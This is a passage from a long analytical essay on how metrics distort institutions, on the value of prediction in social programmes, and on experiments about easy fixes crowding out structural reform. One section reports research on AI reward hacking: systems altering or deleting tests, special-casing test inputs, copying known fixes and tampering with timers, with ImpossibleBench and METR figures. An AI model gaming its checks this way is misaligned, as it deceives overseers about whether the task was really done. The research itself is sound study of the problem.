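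Nguyen's main case comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied how a magazine's rankings affected American law schools. Before the rankings, schools had different missions, such as legal research or serving poor communities, and applicants had to think about which they wanted. Schools that kept an unusual mission fell in the rankings and lost donations and applicants, so most gave it up. Nguyen accepts that the schools may only have been responding to incentives. But he thinks most applicants were captured, because they seemed to want the highest-ranked school for its own sake.

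This is hard to establish from what applicants wrote online, since employers care about the rankings too. Another of his cases partly avoids this problem. The United Nations' Human Development Index ranks countries by quality of life, and the committee behind it warned loudly that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments became intent on moving up even though no money or other concrete reward depended on it, but they may have wanted the prestige.

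Nguyen objects to value capture because we need to adjust our values to our own lives. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to advance up the standard scale of difficulty and was miserable. He then aimed to climb as gracefully as he could, and enjoyed it. Institutions design their metrics to count and compare many people, and someone who adopts one unchanged can't make this kind of adjustment. The problem isn't obvious, since people buy Fitbits because they want the motivation, and everyone gets their values partly from other people. Nguyen doesn't think capture is always wrong, because people also gain clarity and motivation from it.

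His 2026 book *The Score* extends the argument to scoring systems in general and opens with his own career. He went into philosophy for questions about the meaning of life, then became obsessed with journal and department rankings. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), he recalls "writing boring philosophy I hate" to move up. According to the podcast *99% Invisible*, he nearly left the profession after ten years, then decided to ignore the metrics.

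Value capture differs from Goodhart's law because it can do harm even if the number stays accurate. The Fitbits on that holiday may have counted every step correctly. Nguyen's remedy suits a climber, who can change goals at will, better than a public official. An official who privately adjusted the city's measure of success would be doing much the same as the official who secretly switched its ranking. Residents benefit from a fixed measure that officials can't bend, so the council needs to revise it openly.

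### AI systems that raise their scores

Developers train many AI systems by rewarding them for a score, and the system can learn any behaviour that raises it. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for earning a high reward without doing the intended task. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes how this happens with software. Developers restore a public project's code to its state before a real fault was repaired, then ask the system to fix the fault. They count the fault as fixed if the code passes hidden tests that failed before the original repair and passed after it. But a system can also pass by altering or deleting tests, writing code that works only for the test cases, or finding the original repair in the files it has been given.

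It is often hard to tell from a passed test whether the system cheated. To solve this problem, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) wrote tests for *ImpossibleBench* that contradicted the instructions, so a system could pass them all only by breaking a rule (*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, 2026). In one version of the benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed the tests on 76% of the tasks.

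METR, which evaluates AI models, found similar behaviour in tasks that weren't meant to provoke it. In 2025 it reported that OpenAI's o3 had exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at one set of research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at another set, mostly of software tasks. METR suggested this was partly because the model could see the whole scoring program in the first set. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) mentions systems that used stored answers or interfered with the timer that measured their speed, and warns against combining such results into a single rate because they depend so much on the task. These figures also describe models from 2025, so they show that systems can cheat this way, but not how often current ones do.

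Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a system is optimised more strongly for a flawed score. In place of human judges, they used a reward model, a program that rates answers with a single number meant to reflect human preferences. They trained other reward models to imitate it, then optimised a chatbot's answers against the imitations. The original model's score rose at first and then fell. The imitations' scores kept rising, so a developer who watched only them would have had no reason to stop.

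The same problem affects the tests that outsiders use to judge AI systems. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) criticises oversight that relies on benchmarks, because benchmarks don't capture how models "perform for the test".

### What better measurement can repair

In *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach recommend that developers borrow a method from the social sciences. Developers should separate the concept they care about, such as need, from how they measure it, and then test whether the measure captures the concept. For shelter nights, officials could ask whether the measure covers everyone without a home, whether it agrees with other evidence such as street counts, and whether it changes for irrelevant reasons, such as a shelter adding beds. They should also consider what will happen once the measure is in use. Asking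 whether the measure covered everyone would have revealed that it missed people sleeping in cars, and comparing predicted costs with illness revealed the fault in the hospital's algorithm.

These tests require some independent evidence about the concept, and people have to agree roughly on what the concept means. A street count cannot settle whether "the families in greatest need" are those most likely to lose their homes or those who would be homeless for longest. A good result can also go out of date. Shelter nights might have matched the street counts for years before the mayor's promise gave managers a reason to turn people away.

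Averaging several measures reduces noise if their errors are independent. If the inspector gives a school four tests with independent noise and the average score is 3, the expected true value is 2.4, compared with 1.5 for a single test with the same score. If all four tests contain the same error, the expected value stays at 1.5. A hospital that combined costs, appointments and prescriptions would have this problem, because patients who can't get care score low on all three. Combining measures also doesn't stop people from aiming at the total. The law-school ranking combined entrance grades, test scores and employment rates, and schools still reorganised themselves around it.

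Officials can also revise a target when they find out how people are gaming it. The council, for example, could add nights spent in cars to its count. But each change makes it harder to compare one year with another, and managers will adapt to the new target as well. Officials may also revise a target because they are about to miss it.

A more drastic solution is to keep the test secret. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests from the AI systems reduced successful cheating almost to zero. A housing office that hid its criteria would be harder to game, but tenants could no longer read the criteria and dispute them. This openness was the main argument for writing objectives down. The office could instead publish its criteria and check the results by, for example, interviewing 100 randomly chosen applicants each year about where they had slept. Shelter managers couldn't easily influence the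 answers, because they wouldn't know whom the office would interview.

In his new book, *Algorithmic Realism*, Ben Green judges algorithms more by what they do in the world than by accuracy scores or fairness metrics, according to the introduction to an interview about the book (Hendrix, 2026, *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice*). This brings the measure closer to the aim, but somebody still has to decide which effects to count and how to count them.

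The interviews would achieve little if the housing office's staff had come to regard shelter nights as the aim, because the staff wouldn't see an increase in nights spent in cars as a failure. The council, or the people sleeping in the cars, would need the power to make the office treat that increase as a failure.

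## Whether better prediction is what social programmes lack

Suppose the invented city has settled what to measure, and the council finds extra money for its eviction programme. It could buy better data and a more accurate model, so that the 100 places go to the right families more often, or it could keep its present model and pay for more places. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Perdomo, 2024) proposes comparing these options by the prediction-access ratio, which is the gain from serving more people divided by the gain from predicting better who needs help. If the ratio is 3, expanding the programme does three times as much good as improving the model, so expansion is the better buy unless it costs more than three times as much.

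### Finding the worst-off fifth

Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, apply the ratio to agencies that want to find the people in the worst position. A caseworker can't see everybody, so a model chooses whom to screen, meaning whom the caseworker will look at more closely. Three quantities describe the system:

- α (alpha) is the share of people the agency can screen.
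- β (beta) is the share of people who count as the worst-off.
- R² is the share of the variation in people's outcomes that the model explains. It is 0 for a model that predicts the average for everyone and 1 for a perfect model.

The value of the system, V, is the share of the worst-off whom the agency screens. If people's outcomes and the model's errors both follow bell curves, then:

V = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); √R²) / β

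Φ⁻¹(α) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share α of people below it. Φ₂ is the chance that two quantities with a correlation of √R² both fall below their cut-offs, which here means that someone is in the worst-off group and has a predicted outcome bad enough to be on the screening list. Dividing by β gives the share of the worst-off who are on the list.

In a population of 1,000, the worst-off fifth is 200 people. The formula gives these results:

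| | Share screened | R² | Share of the worst-off found | People found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 20% | 0 | 20% | 40 |
| Present system | 20% | 0.25 | 43.6% | 87 |
| Better prediction | 20% | 0.45 | 54.4% | 109 |
| More screening | 40% | 0.25 | 69.0% | 138 |

Screening another fifth of the population adds 25.4 percentage points, about 2.4 times the 10.8 points gained by raising R² by 0.2. If screening the extra 200 people costs $20,000, improving the model is better value only if it costs less than about $8,500. To find 138 people without screening more than it does now, the agency would need a model with an R² of about 0.72.

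### Where prediction matters most

Perdomo's original result is about an agency that ranks people by how much they would benefit, rather than by how badly off they are. If benefits follow a bell curve and the model is linear, the ratio for small improvements is √R²/α. For a programme that can serve 3% of people (α = 0.03) with a model whose R² is 0.09, the ratio is 0.3/0.03, or 10. The ratio is usually higher when the benefit is all or nothing, such as getting a job. The formula is then √(1 − R²) / α^(1/(1 − R²)), which gives about 45 for the same programme.

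Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove a similar result for finding the worst-off. If a model has some predictive power and the agency can screen only a tiny share of people, the ratio becomes very large. They also compare equal small increases in screening and R², such as one more percentage point of people screened and 0.01 more R². More screening does at least as well whenever R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, the worst-off are between 3% and 50% of the population, and the agency can screen no more people than that group contains. They think most real programmes are in or near this range.

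Better prediction matters most at the two extremes of accuracy. If an agency has been choosing a fifth of the population at random, a model with an R² of only 0.01 raises the share of the worst-off it finds from 20% to 24%, because an R² of 0.01 means a correlation of 0.1 between predictions and actual outcomes. Screening another 1% of the population at random would raise the share only to 21%. Once R² is 0.25, raising it by another 0.01 adds about 0.6 percentage points, while screening another 1% of the population adds about 1.6.

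At the other extreme, an agency with an R² of 0.99 and just enough capacity for the whole group still misses five or six of every 100 people in it. Raising R² to 1 would let the agency find them all, but few agencies will ever be in this position.

### German jobseekers

Because real data don't follow bell curves so neatly, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also used the records of 274,515 German jobseekers, covering 553,980 periods of unemployment that began between 2010 and 2015. They trained a model to predict the length of unemployment, using people who lost their jobs in 2010 and 2011. When they tested it on people who lost theirs in 2015, its R² was 0.15.

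About 15% of the periods of unemployment lasted more than a year, which is the German definition of long-term unemployment. If an employment office used this model to select the 10% of jobseekers with the highest predicted risk, it would find 28% of the long-term unemployed. If it selected 25%, it would find 56%. To find three quarters of them, it would have to select about 40% of jobseekers.

The researchers then compared screening another 10% of jobseekers with raising R² by 0.1, which they simulated by moving every prediction closer to the truth. Screening more jobseekers generally found more people than improving the predictions did. Improving the predictions did better when they started from random selection, provided the office could screen at least a tenth of jobseekers.

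The study also tested a much simpler model, a decision tree with four levels of questions that fits on one sheet of paper. The share of the worst-off it identified was between 1% and 8% lower. A caseworker could explain the tree to a jobseeker, and the office could spend the savings on seeing more people.

A follow-up by Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, used another sample of German records and found that people's past dealings with the employment agency held most of the useful information, while other administrative data added little. But both studies measure whom an office would find, not whether its advice or training would get those people into work sooner.

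### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

In 2012 Wisconsin launched a statewide Dropout Early Warning System, whose predictions researchers could check against what later happened to the pupils. Every year the system used more than 40 facts about each pupil in grades 5 to 8, such as test scores and family income, to estimate the pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. Schools saw a label of low, moderate or high risk, and the state advised them to attend to the high-risk pupils first. About 11% of pupils were labelled high risk.

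*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) followed about 215,000 pupils. The risk labels were informative, as nearly 97% of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk pupils and fewer than 70% of high-risk pupils. The scores were less reliable for comparing white pupils with others. Among pupils who in fact had an 80% chance of graduating, white pupils had a predicted chance of about 35% and other pupils about 60%. A school that helped pupils with the lowest predicted chances first would therefore have put white pupils ahead of others who needed help just as much.

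To test whether the labels helped, the researchers compared pupils just above and below the line between moderate and high risk. These pupils were almost the same apart from their label, so a jump in the graduation rate at the line would suggest that the label had led schools to help. The high-risk label seemed to raise the chance of graduating by about 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 12, so the system may have helped a good deal or not at all. One possible reason for the lack of a clear effect is that schools had too little guidance or money to act on the warnings.

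The researchers then asked whether schools needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as average maths scores and local incomes. Of the 11% of pupils whom the full model ranked as most at risk, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% for the school-level model.

Whether that gap matters depends on whether help does more for pupils at higher risk. Of 1,000 pupils the full model identifies as high-risk, 390 won't graduate on time, compared with 320 of 1,000 identified by the school-level model. But if help adds 5 percentage points to the chances of any pupil who is not already very likely to graduate, giving it to either group produces 50 more graduates. Perdomo and colleagues made this assumption and found no sign in their data that the effect varied. The assumption may still be wrong, since people at higher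 risk gained more on average in most of the trials that Sharma and Wilder reanalysed.

School-level data worked well because Wisconsin's districts are so segregated by income. Five of more than 500 high schools produced 10% of the state's dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that school-level prediction was also "much more actionable". A state can give a school smaller classes or better buildings, which it can't give to one pupil. But school-level prediction overlooks struggling pupils in successful schools. About 10% of all pupils were outside the school-level model's high-risk group even though the full model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating.

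The researchers warn against applying their result to places with a different geography, such as New York City. A theoretical model by Shirali and colleagues, described in *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026), supports this caution. In that model, choosing individuals works better than choosing whole units, such as schools, only when inequality between units is low and the budget is large. Individual scores did beat neighbourhood targeting in Mashiat and colleagues' simulation of eviction outreach.

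### Child protection

There is better evidence that a risk score can help in child protection. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together*, ran a randomised trial with 4,681 participants in an American county where teams of social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The teams have only minutes for each report and investigate about 30% of reports. For randomly chosen families, the team could look at a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would place the child in foster care within two years.

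Children in the families with a score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. Teams with the score investigated no more families overall, so the improvement didn't come from extra capacity. They also investigated fewer low-risk Black children, a group that teams without the score investigated at much higher rates than other low-risk children. Only 4% of the children in the trial were Black, so this part of the evidence is weaker.

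The workers did not simply follow the score, although the result looks like a clear success for prediction. They investigated more of the children who were later harmed, but not more of those with high scores. The score used records that the workers could already see, and their notes suggest that it spared them from searching through a family's history and let them think about what had changed. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the score did better than the score alone would have done. A more accurate score might therefore have added little, and one that took longer to read could have made things worse.

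*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports a second trial, covering 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Access to a score reduced later reports of maltreatment, but it also increased services and foster-care placements for the children at highest risk. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from doing more for these families rather than from choosing them better. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University as a success for data-driven advising. Graduation rose by 7 percentage points, but the students got advice as well as predictions, so some of this gain may also have come from the help itself.

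### What the ratio leaves out

Costs can reverse the advice. In the example of the worst-off fifth, where the ratio is 2.4, an agency should improve its model if screening another fifth of people costs four times as much as raising R² by 0.2. But Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues found that, even at a cost ratio of four to one, more screening is better value for money for agencies that can screen very few people.

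The answer can also reverse with the choice of welfare measure. The 2026 follow-up simulated a cash transfer programme with survey data on 4,694 Ethiopian households. The planner could spend $100 on paying another household or $13 on surveying another to learn how poor it was. A typical programme might have data on 20% of households and pay 5% of them. If the aim is to reach as many poor households as possible, paying slightly more households does far more good than surveying slightly more, but costs about eight times as much. The benefit per dollar is therefore almost the same, so the typical programme already has the right balance.

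The researchers then switched to a standard formula from development economics. With the setting they used, an extra dollar is worth eight times as much to a household with half the income. Reaching the very poorest then matters much more, so the planner should make fewer payments and spend more on surveys, even though the households and prices are the same as before. Before a finance ministry can know whether it needs better prediction, it has to decide how much more it cares about the poorest than about the merely poor, and it can't get that weighting from the ratio.

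The calculations also assign no penalty to screening someone who turns out not to need it. That assumption is reasonable for career advice but would be a bad one for Amsterdam's welfare investigations. Perdomo limits his results to programmes that hand out benefits. Where screening is a burden, as it is for a family under investigation, the ratio understates the value of better prediction.

More screening is also different from structural reform. A city can double its rent-support places without changing rents. Wisconsin's figures allow a rough comparison of the two approaches. The state has about 65,000 pupils in each grade, so around 7,000 a year would get the high-risk label. If the label raised each of these pupils' chances of graduating by 5 percentage points, about 360 more would graduate each year. The five worst high schools have graduation rates of around 70%. Raising those rates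 to the state's 90% would prevent two thirds of the schools' dropouts, so roughly 430 more pupils would graduate each year.

The two figures are close, and both are uncertain. The label may have no effect, and nobody has shown how to raise the five schools to the state average or what it would cost. Perdomo and colleagues conclude that Wisconsin has little trouble finding the pupils who need help but lacks interventions, "structural or otherwise", that reliably change their lives. This supports the critics who say that prediction gets too much credit, but it also challenges the assumption that a structural reform would work if the state paid for it.

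### Whether stronger AI changes the answer

AI systems have improved enormously since Wisconsin built its model, so agencies might hope for a much higher R², but some of the limits don't depend on the model. If a fifth of people are badly off and an agency can screen only 5% of the population, even a perfect model would let it find only a quarter of them.

Life outcomes have also proved hard to predict. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds …*, used data on American children from birth to age 9 to predict 484 facts about them and their families at age 15. They had more than 15,000 variables and trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median R² was 0.03. For the median outcome, the best model's R² was only 0.01 higher than a single-variable model's.

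Some outcomes were much easier to predict. Household income had an R² of 0.53, which is encouraging for programmes that aim at poverty. The highest value was 0.63, for whether the child's parents were married to each other. No outcome reached 0.72, the value needed to match a doubling of screening in the example of the worst-off fifth. But the sample had only 2,121 families, and the researchers used established rather than the newest methods.

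In *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) compared newer and older methods. They invited researchers to predict which Dutch adults would have a child within three years. Some teams used official records on the whole population, and others used a survey of fewer than 1,400 people. The organisers scored the models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the people who have a child and is usually right when it predicts one. With the official records, a fine-tuned language model and a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, both scored 0.57, while an older method based on decision trees scored 0.59.

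The best survey model scored 0.76. Births were more common in the survey sample, which makes a high score easier, but the survey model also had smaller errors than the model that used official records when the organisers tested both on the same people. Its advantage came largely from asking people whether they intended to have children. Answers to that question alone gave a score of 0.64. More data of the same kind helped little, since the official-records model hardly improved after its first 100,000 people.

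Even an ideal model would fall short of a perfect score, because conception and pregnancy depend partly on chance. The organisers estimate that the highest possible score for the official records is between 0.88 and 0.96, so chance explains only part of the shortfall. Better methods might close some of the gap.

A more encouraging result comes from *LifeSentence*, in which Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) wrote out the lives of about 65,000 Germans as sequences of events, such as leaving school or marrying, and trained a language model with 24 billion parameters to continue them. The model predicted the type of the next event correctly 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for the best conventional method. It got both the event and the person's age right 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.0%. Its advantage was therefore mainly in predicting when events would happen, which could matter a great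 deal to an eviction programme that has to reach families before the court date. But some of these events follow a fixed order, as when military service begins and then ends, and predicting them is easier than finding the people who will be worst off.

The *LifeSentence* model is small by the standards of late 2026, and Cantrell and colleagues didn't test language models. A stronger system might do better with the same records, though the Dutch results suggest that it would gain more from new information, such as people's own plans. AI could make better prediction cheaper by helping to collect this information, for example by interviewing jobseekers. But it could also make expanding access cheaper if it took over the paperwork that fills caseworkers' days, because they could then see more people. The advice would then depend on which cost fell further.

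## Experiments on whether an easy solution weakens support for a harder one

A cheap, accurate eviction model might do some good and still leave voters less interested in rent reform. Researchers have tested for this kind of displacement in randomised experiments, mostly on climate and savings policy. A typical experiment measures support for a costly reform, such as a carbon tax, in two groups, only one of which is offered a cheap alternative. The difference in support between the groups estimates how much the alternative crowds out the reform.

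The cheap alternative in these experiments is often a nudge, which changes how a choice is presented but leaves people as free to choose as before. Like the invented city's list, nudges are inexpensive and leave taxes and prices alone. But a nudge needs no algorithm. The harder policies also differ, because a carbon tax costs almost everyone something, while landlords would bear much of the cost of rent reform and many voters would gain from it. The experiments can therefore show that an easy solution sometimes weakens support for a harder one, but not how often algorithms do this.

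### A green default and a carbon tax

In 2017 the economist Richard Thaler, who had popularised nudges with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, remarked that there was little evidence that anyone treated nudges as a replacement for stronger policies. The only reference he had seen was to an opinion article that George Loewenstein had co-written. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019) recall in *The Hidden Cost of Nudging* that two of them read Thaler's remark over lunch, and that the three then designed an experiment to test whether people do treat nudges as a replacement.

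In one experiment, 201 Americans read about two policies. One would make electricity companies enrol households in a renewable energy plan by default, with the option to opt out. The other was a tax of $40 per ton of carbon. Everyone rated both policies and then imagined being a policymaker. Half of them, chosen at random, could adopt the tax or do nothing, and 70% adopted the tax. The rest could adopt the tax, the default, both or neither, and only 55% adopted the tax, alone or with the default.

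The researchers then ran several variations. In some of them, people decided on the two policies one at a time, and the researchers compared those who decided on the tax first with those who decided on the default first. A result is significant at the 5% level if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time.

| Experiment | Support for the tax without the default, or before it | Support with the default, or after it | Significant at 5%? |
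|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax | 70% | 55% | Yes |
| The same experiment repeated | 72% | 63% | No |
| Repeated, stressing what the tax would cost people | 46% | 38% | No |
| Costly carbon tax, green-energy default | 45% | 26% | Yes |
| Costly carbon tax, retirement-savings default | 44% | 44% | No |
| Carbon tax, in sequence | 61% | 43% | Yes |
| Higher social security contributions and benefits, savings default, in sequence | 59% | 41% | Yes |
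| Policy-school alumni, carbon tax | 76% | 59% | Yes |
| Policy-school alumni, social security | 64% | 54% | No |
| Final experiment, carbon tax, in sequence | 70% | 60% | No |

The repeat of the first experiment, with twice as many people, found a drop about half as large. The result was not statistically significant in either the repeat or the version that stressed the cost, but the researchers found an effect when they analysed the two together. Support for the costly tax fell by 8 points in one experiment and 19 in another, so the size of the effect is uncertain even for nearly identical questions.

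Adding a retirement-savings default had no effect on support for the tax, though it should have reduced support if people simply disliked adopting two policies at once. The effect also ran in only one direction, since people who had already decided on the tax were as keen on the easier policy as anyone else.

The alumni came from a public policy school at Carnegie Mellon University. Of the 4,455 whom the researchers contacted, 641 completed the survey, and just over half of those said they had worked in a role that influenced public policy. The alumni rated each default as slightly more effective than the corresponding tax. Despite their expertise, their support for a tax still fell when a default was also offered, and among those with policy experience the drop was significant for social security as well as for carbon.

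Support for the tax can drop in these experiments without anyone coming to think worse of it. Suppose someone believes that the tax is better than nothing, but that the default would do nearly as much at less cost. That person would adopt the tax if it were the only option and the default if both were available, without changing their mind about either. The tax still loses a supporter, which is what crowding out means, but the remedy would be to correct the person's belief about the default.

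### False hope and the wish to avoid a cost

Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein attribute the effect to false hope. People want to do something about climate change but don't want to pay much for it, so they are tempted to exaggerate what a painless policy can achieve. Participants in the first experiment rated the default's effectiveness at 3.23 out of 5 and the tax's at 3.16, although the tax would cut emissions far more. Mistaken ratings can't fully explain the effect, because the default also reduced support for the tax among people who knew that the tax was more effective.

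The evidence that people are trying to avoid a cost is mixed. Support for the tax fell by about 8 points whether or not the researchers stressed its cost. If people were trying to avoid that cost, stressing it should have made the default more tempting.

The final experiment tested two ways to remove the effect. Support for the tax was 70% among people who considered it first and 60% among those who considered the default first. A third group also considered the default first, but read that its total effect on emissions would be small, and 72% of them supported the tax. A fourth group read that the government could use the tax revenue to lower other taxes, and 73% of them supported the tax. Support for the default hardly changed, at 79% among people who had read that its effect would be small and 82% among those who hadn't.

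This is encouraging, but the experiment had no group that read the extra information without considering the default first. News of lower taxes elsewhere might make a carbon tax more popular whether or not people have considered the default, so the information may have offset the crowding out rather than prevented it.

Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, reviews the wider evidence and notes that crowding-out effects are often small. She advises promoting only steps that achieve a good deal, being honest about how much they achieve, choosing steps that resemble the desired policy, and presenting the steps and the policy as parts of one larger goal. For example, appeals to save energy to protect the environment can increase support for environmental policy, while appeals to save energy to save money sometimes reduce it.

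The advice about resemblance is hard to reconcile with the carbon tax experiments, where the default that resembled the tax was the one that reduced support for it. Raimi's evidence is mostly about pairs of personal actions, such as buying efficient light bulbs and then efficient appliances, and she acknowledges that researchers know less about how people relate actions to policies. People who buy the bulbs may start to see themselves as energy savers, while people who adopt a default on behalf of the whole country may think the problem has been dealt with.

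A city could follow the advice about honesty at almost no cost. When it announced its list, it could say that the list should prevent 40 of the 250 expected evictions and that the other 210 families would still lose their homes. But Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein point out that policymakers who want to avoid a costlier policy, and consultants who want more business, may be motivated to exaggerate what a nudge can do.

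### Attention, blame and voluntary restraint

An easy solution might also change what people think the problem is. *Costly Distractions* (Hagmann, Liao and colleagues, 2023) tested this in two experiments with 1,800 people, on climate change, retirement savings and public health. Some participants learned about policies aimed at individual behaviour, such as awareness campaigns, and others about systemic policies, such as taxes and mandates. Those who had learned about individual policies were more likely to propose other individual policies, and to hold individuals rather than organisations responsible for the problem. They were also more likely to give money to a group that educates individuals than to one that seeks systemic reform.

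The researchers call this an "attentional opportunity cost". It fits the worry that a model which scores tenants will make people think about tenants rather than rents. But the comparison group had just read about taxes and mandates, which may have drawn them towards systemic reform, instead of the individual policies drawing others away from it. The donation measure also made people choose between two groups, so it can't show whether they would have given less to reform if they could have supported both causes separately.

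*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) offers a closer parallel to the charge against technology companies. It studied voluntary environmental programmes, in which firms promise to pollute less. Fairly modest programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek strict regulation, especially when every company in an industry had joined. Powles and Nissenbaum made a similar accusation when they called a company's promise to fix its biased system a "strategic concession". The experiments support their view of the psychology, though they tested promises about pollution rather than algorithms.

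Despite such findings, Sunstein (2023) maintains that there is no empirical support for the claim that interventions aimed at helping individuals make systemic reform less likely. The carbon tax experiments don't refute this if it is only about the laws governments pass, because their participants only imagined being policymakers, but it is too strong if it also covers public support. Sunstein's other claim, that officials often use behavioural science to reform institutions, is easier to accept. Even the green default would have been a legal requirement on electricity companies, so it was itself partly a systemic policy.

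### Experiments that found no effect

Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, tested for crowding out. In their first experiment, 303 people in Iran and 308 Australian students rated the effectiveness of ten climate policies. Some saw eight individual and two systemic policies, some saw the reverse, and some saw five of each. Everyone then rated their support for government policies such as carbon taxes and investment in public transport, and said how far society needed to change. The mix of policies they had seen made no significant difference to any main measure in either country.

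The second experiment used only energy policies, because crowding out seemed more likely between closely related measures. About 625 Australian adults saw eight individual policies, eight systemic ones or a science quiz. Again, there was no significant effect.

Bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The average effect across the climate studies by Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein was 0.3 standard deviations. If the true effect were that large and the three groups were equal in size, an experiment the size of the Iranian one would detect a difference between two groups about 57% of the time, and one the size of the larger Australian one about 86%. All three samples would miss the effect only about once in 40 attempts.

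Ghasemi and colleagues suggest that Americans may be more inclined to think that one kind of policy must come at the expense of another. They also note that the 2023 experiments asked people to propose policies, which may have led them to repeat what they had just read. That can't explain the carbon tax results, because those experiments didn't ask for proposals. A more likely reason for the difference is that the carbon tax experiments asked people what they would adopt, while the Australians and Iranians rated each policy separately and so couldn't choose an easy one over a harder one. Their ratings also covered many policies, so steady support for better trains could have hidden a fall in support for an unpopular tax.

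Each design resembles a different political situation. A council with a list and a rent reform on the same agenda faces much the same choice as the Americans who could adopt a default, a tax or both. A resident who sees a few news stories about the list and hears about rent reform months later is more like the Australians. One finding from daily life does point towards crowding out. Australian adults who said they came across more individual solutions were slightly less supportive of climate policy. But the study did not assign that exposure at random, and the same people were less likely to think that individual solutions could replace systemic ones.

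Climate researchers have had a similar argument about solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. Many fear that people who learn about it will see less need to cut emissions. Geoengineering is a harder test than a green default because it is a large technical fix for the same problem that the reform addresses. *Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (2024) describes an experiment with 2,284 Americans that measured what people did as well as what they said, recording donations to climate charities and clicks on petitions. Information about geoengineering had no significant effect on either. *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect* reports a similar result among about 340,000 people on Facebook, except when the messengers or the wording were extreme.

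In earlier work, Raimi and colleagues found that a very positive description of geoengineering reduced Americans' support for cutting emissions, while a more balanced one did not. The balanced description mentions risks, and some people may take climate change more seriously once they learn that scientists are considering something so drastic. An eviction model sounds much less alarming, so it might not provoke that reaction.

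### Good news about AI

The closest test involving AI is by Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read good news about AI and the environment, bad news or nothing. The good news was that AI could reduce energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050. The bad news was that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. The participants then answered questions on a scale from −100 to 100.

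Good news raised support for government subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling by about 15 points. It lowered support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by about 4 points, from an average of 42 among people who had read nothing. The abstract lists "lower support for regulation" among the results of positive messages but omits that this fall was not statistically significant at the 5% level. If the good news had no effect, a fall at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. That figure counts only falls, as the researchers had specified in advance. Including equally large rises would give about 14%.

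When the good news came from a news article rather than a scientific study, support fell by 6 points, which was statistically significant in the one-sided test. But the source made little difference to people's views on policy overall, so this is weak evidence that news articles have a special effect.

Even a clear fall in support for environmental regulation of AI companies would not have shown that AI displaces reform, because someone who learns that AI saves energy has a sensible reason to think those companies need less regulation. Displacement would mean that people also became less willing to support measures such as a carbon tax or stricter building standards, and the survey didn't ask about either. The rise in support for subsidies is more relevant, because a government might take the money from something else, but people didn't have to say what they would cut. The good news also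 included a version of Raimi's remedy by saying that AI could cut energy use by 40% if governments combined it with efficiency policies and low-carbon power. This may have reminded readers that the technology wasn't enough by itself.

*Techno-Optimism Reduces Willingness to Address Climate Change* is closer to the critics' claim, but its evidence is weaker. In a survey of 23,395 Dutch people, those who believed innovation alone could deal with climate change were 18.7% less likely to be willing to contribute 1% of their household income. The researchers used a causal model to adjust for other differences between people. But people who don't want to pay may believe technology will make payment unnecessary because they have a motive to, and no adjustment can fully rule that out.

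In June 2026, Bottan and Preuss registered *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, an experiment that does include questions about a structural reform. They planned to show 1,500 people one of three videos, about technology that replaces workers, technology that makes workers more productive, or an unrelated economic topic, and then ask about redistribution and the regulation of AI. The results could show whether people want less redistribution when they expect technology to raise wages, but not whether they want less because a government has adopted a technical programme for the poor.

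### A direct test

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which people learn about an algorithm for a social problem and then decide on a structural reform for the same problem. Such an experiment would be straightforward to run in a city whose council was about to vote on rent reform. Researchers could divide residents at random into five groups:

| Group | What residents read before deciding on rent reform |
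|---|---|
| Problem only | The city expects 250 evictions this year |
| Algorithm | The same, and a new model will choose whom to help, which should prevent 40 of them |
| Caseworkers | The same, but extra caseworkers will prevent the 40 |
| Unrelated algorithm | The problem, and a new model will shorten bus journeys |
| Algorithm and its limits | As for the algorithm, with a reminder that 210 families will still lose their homes |

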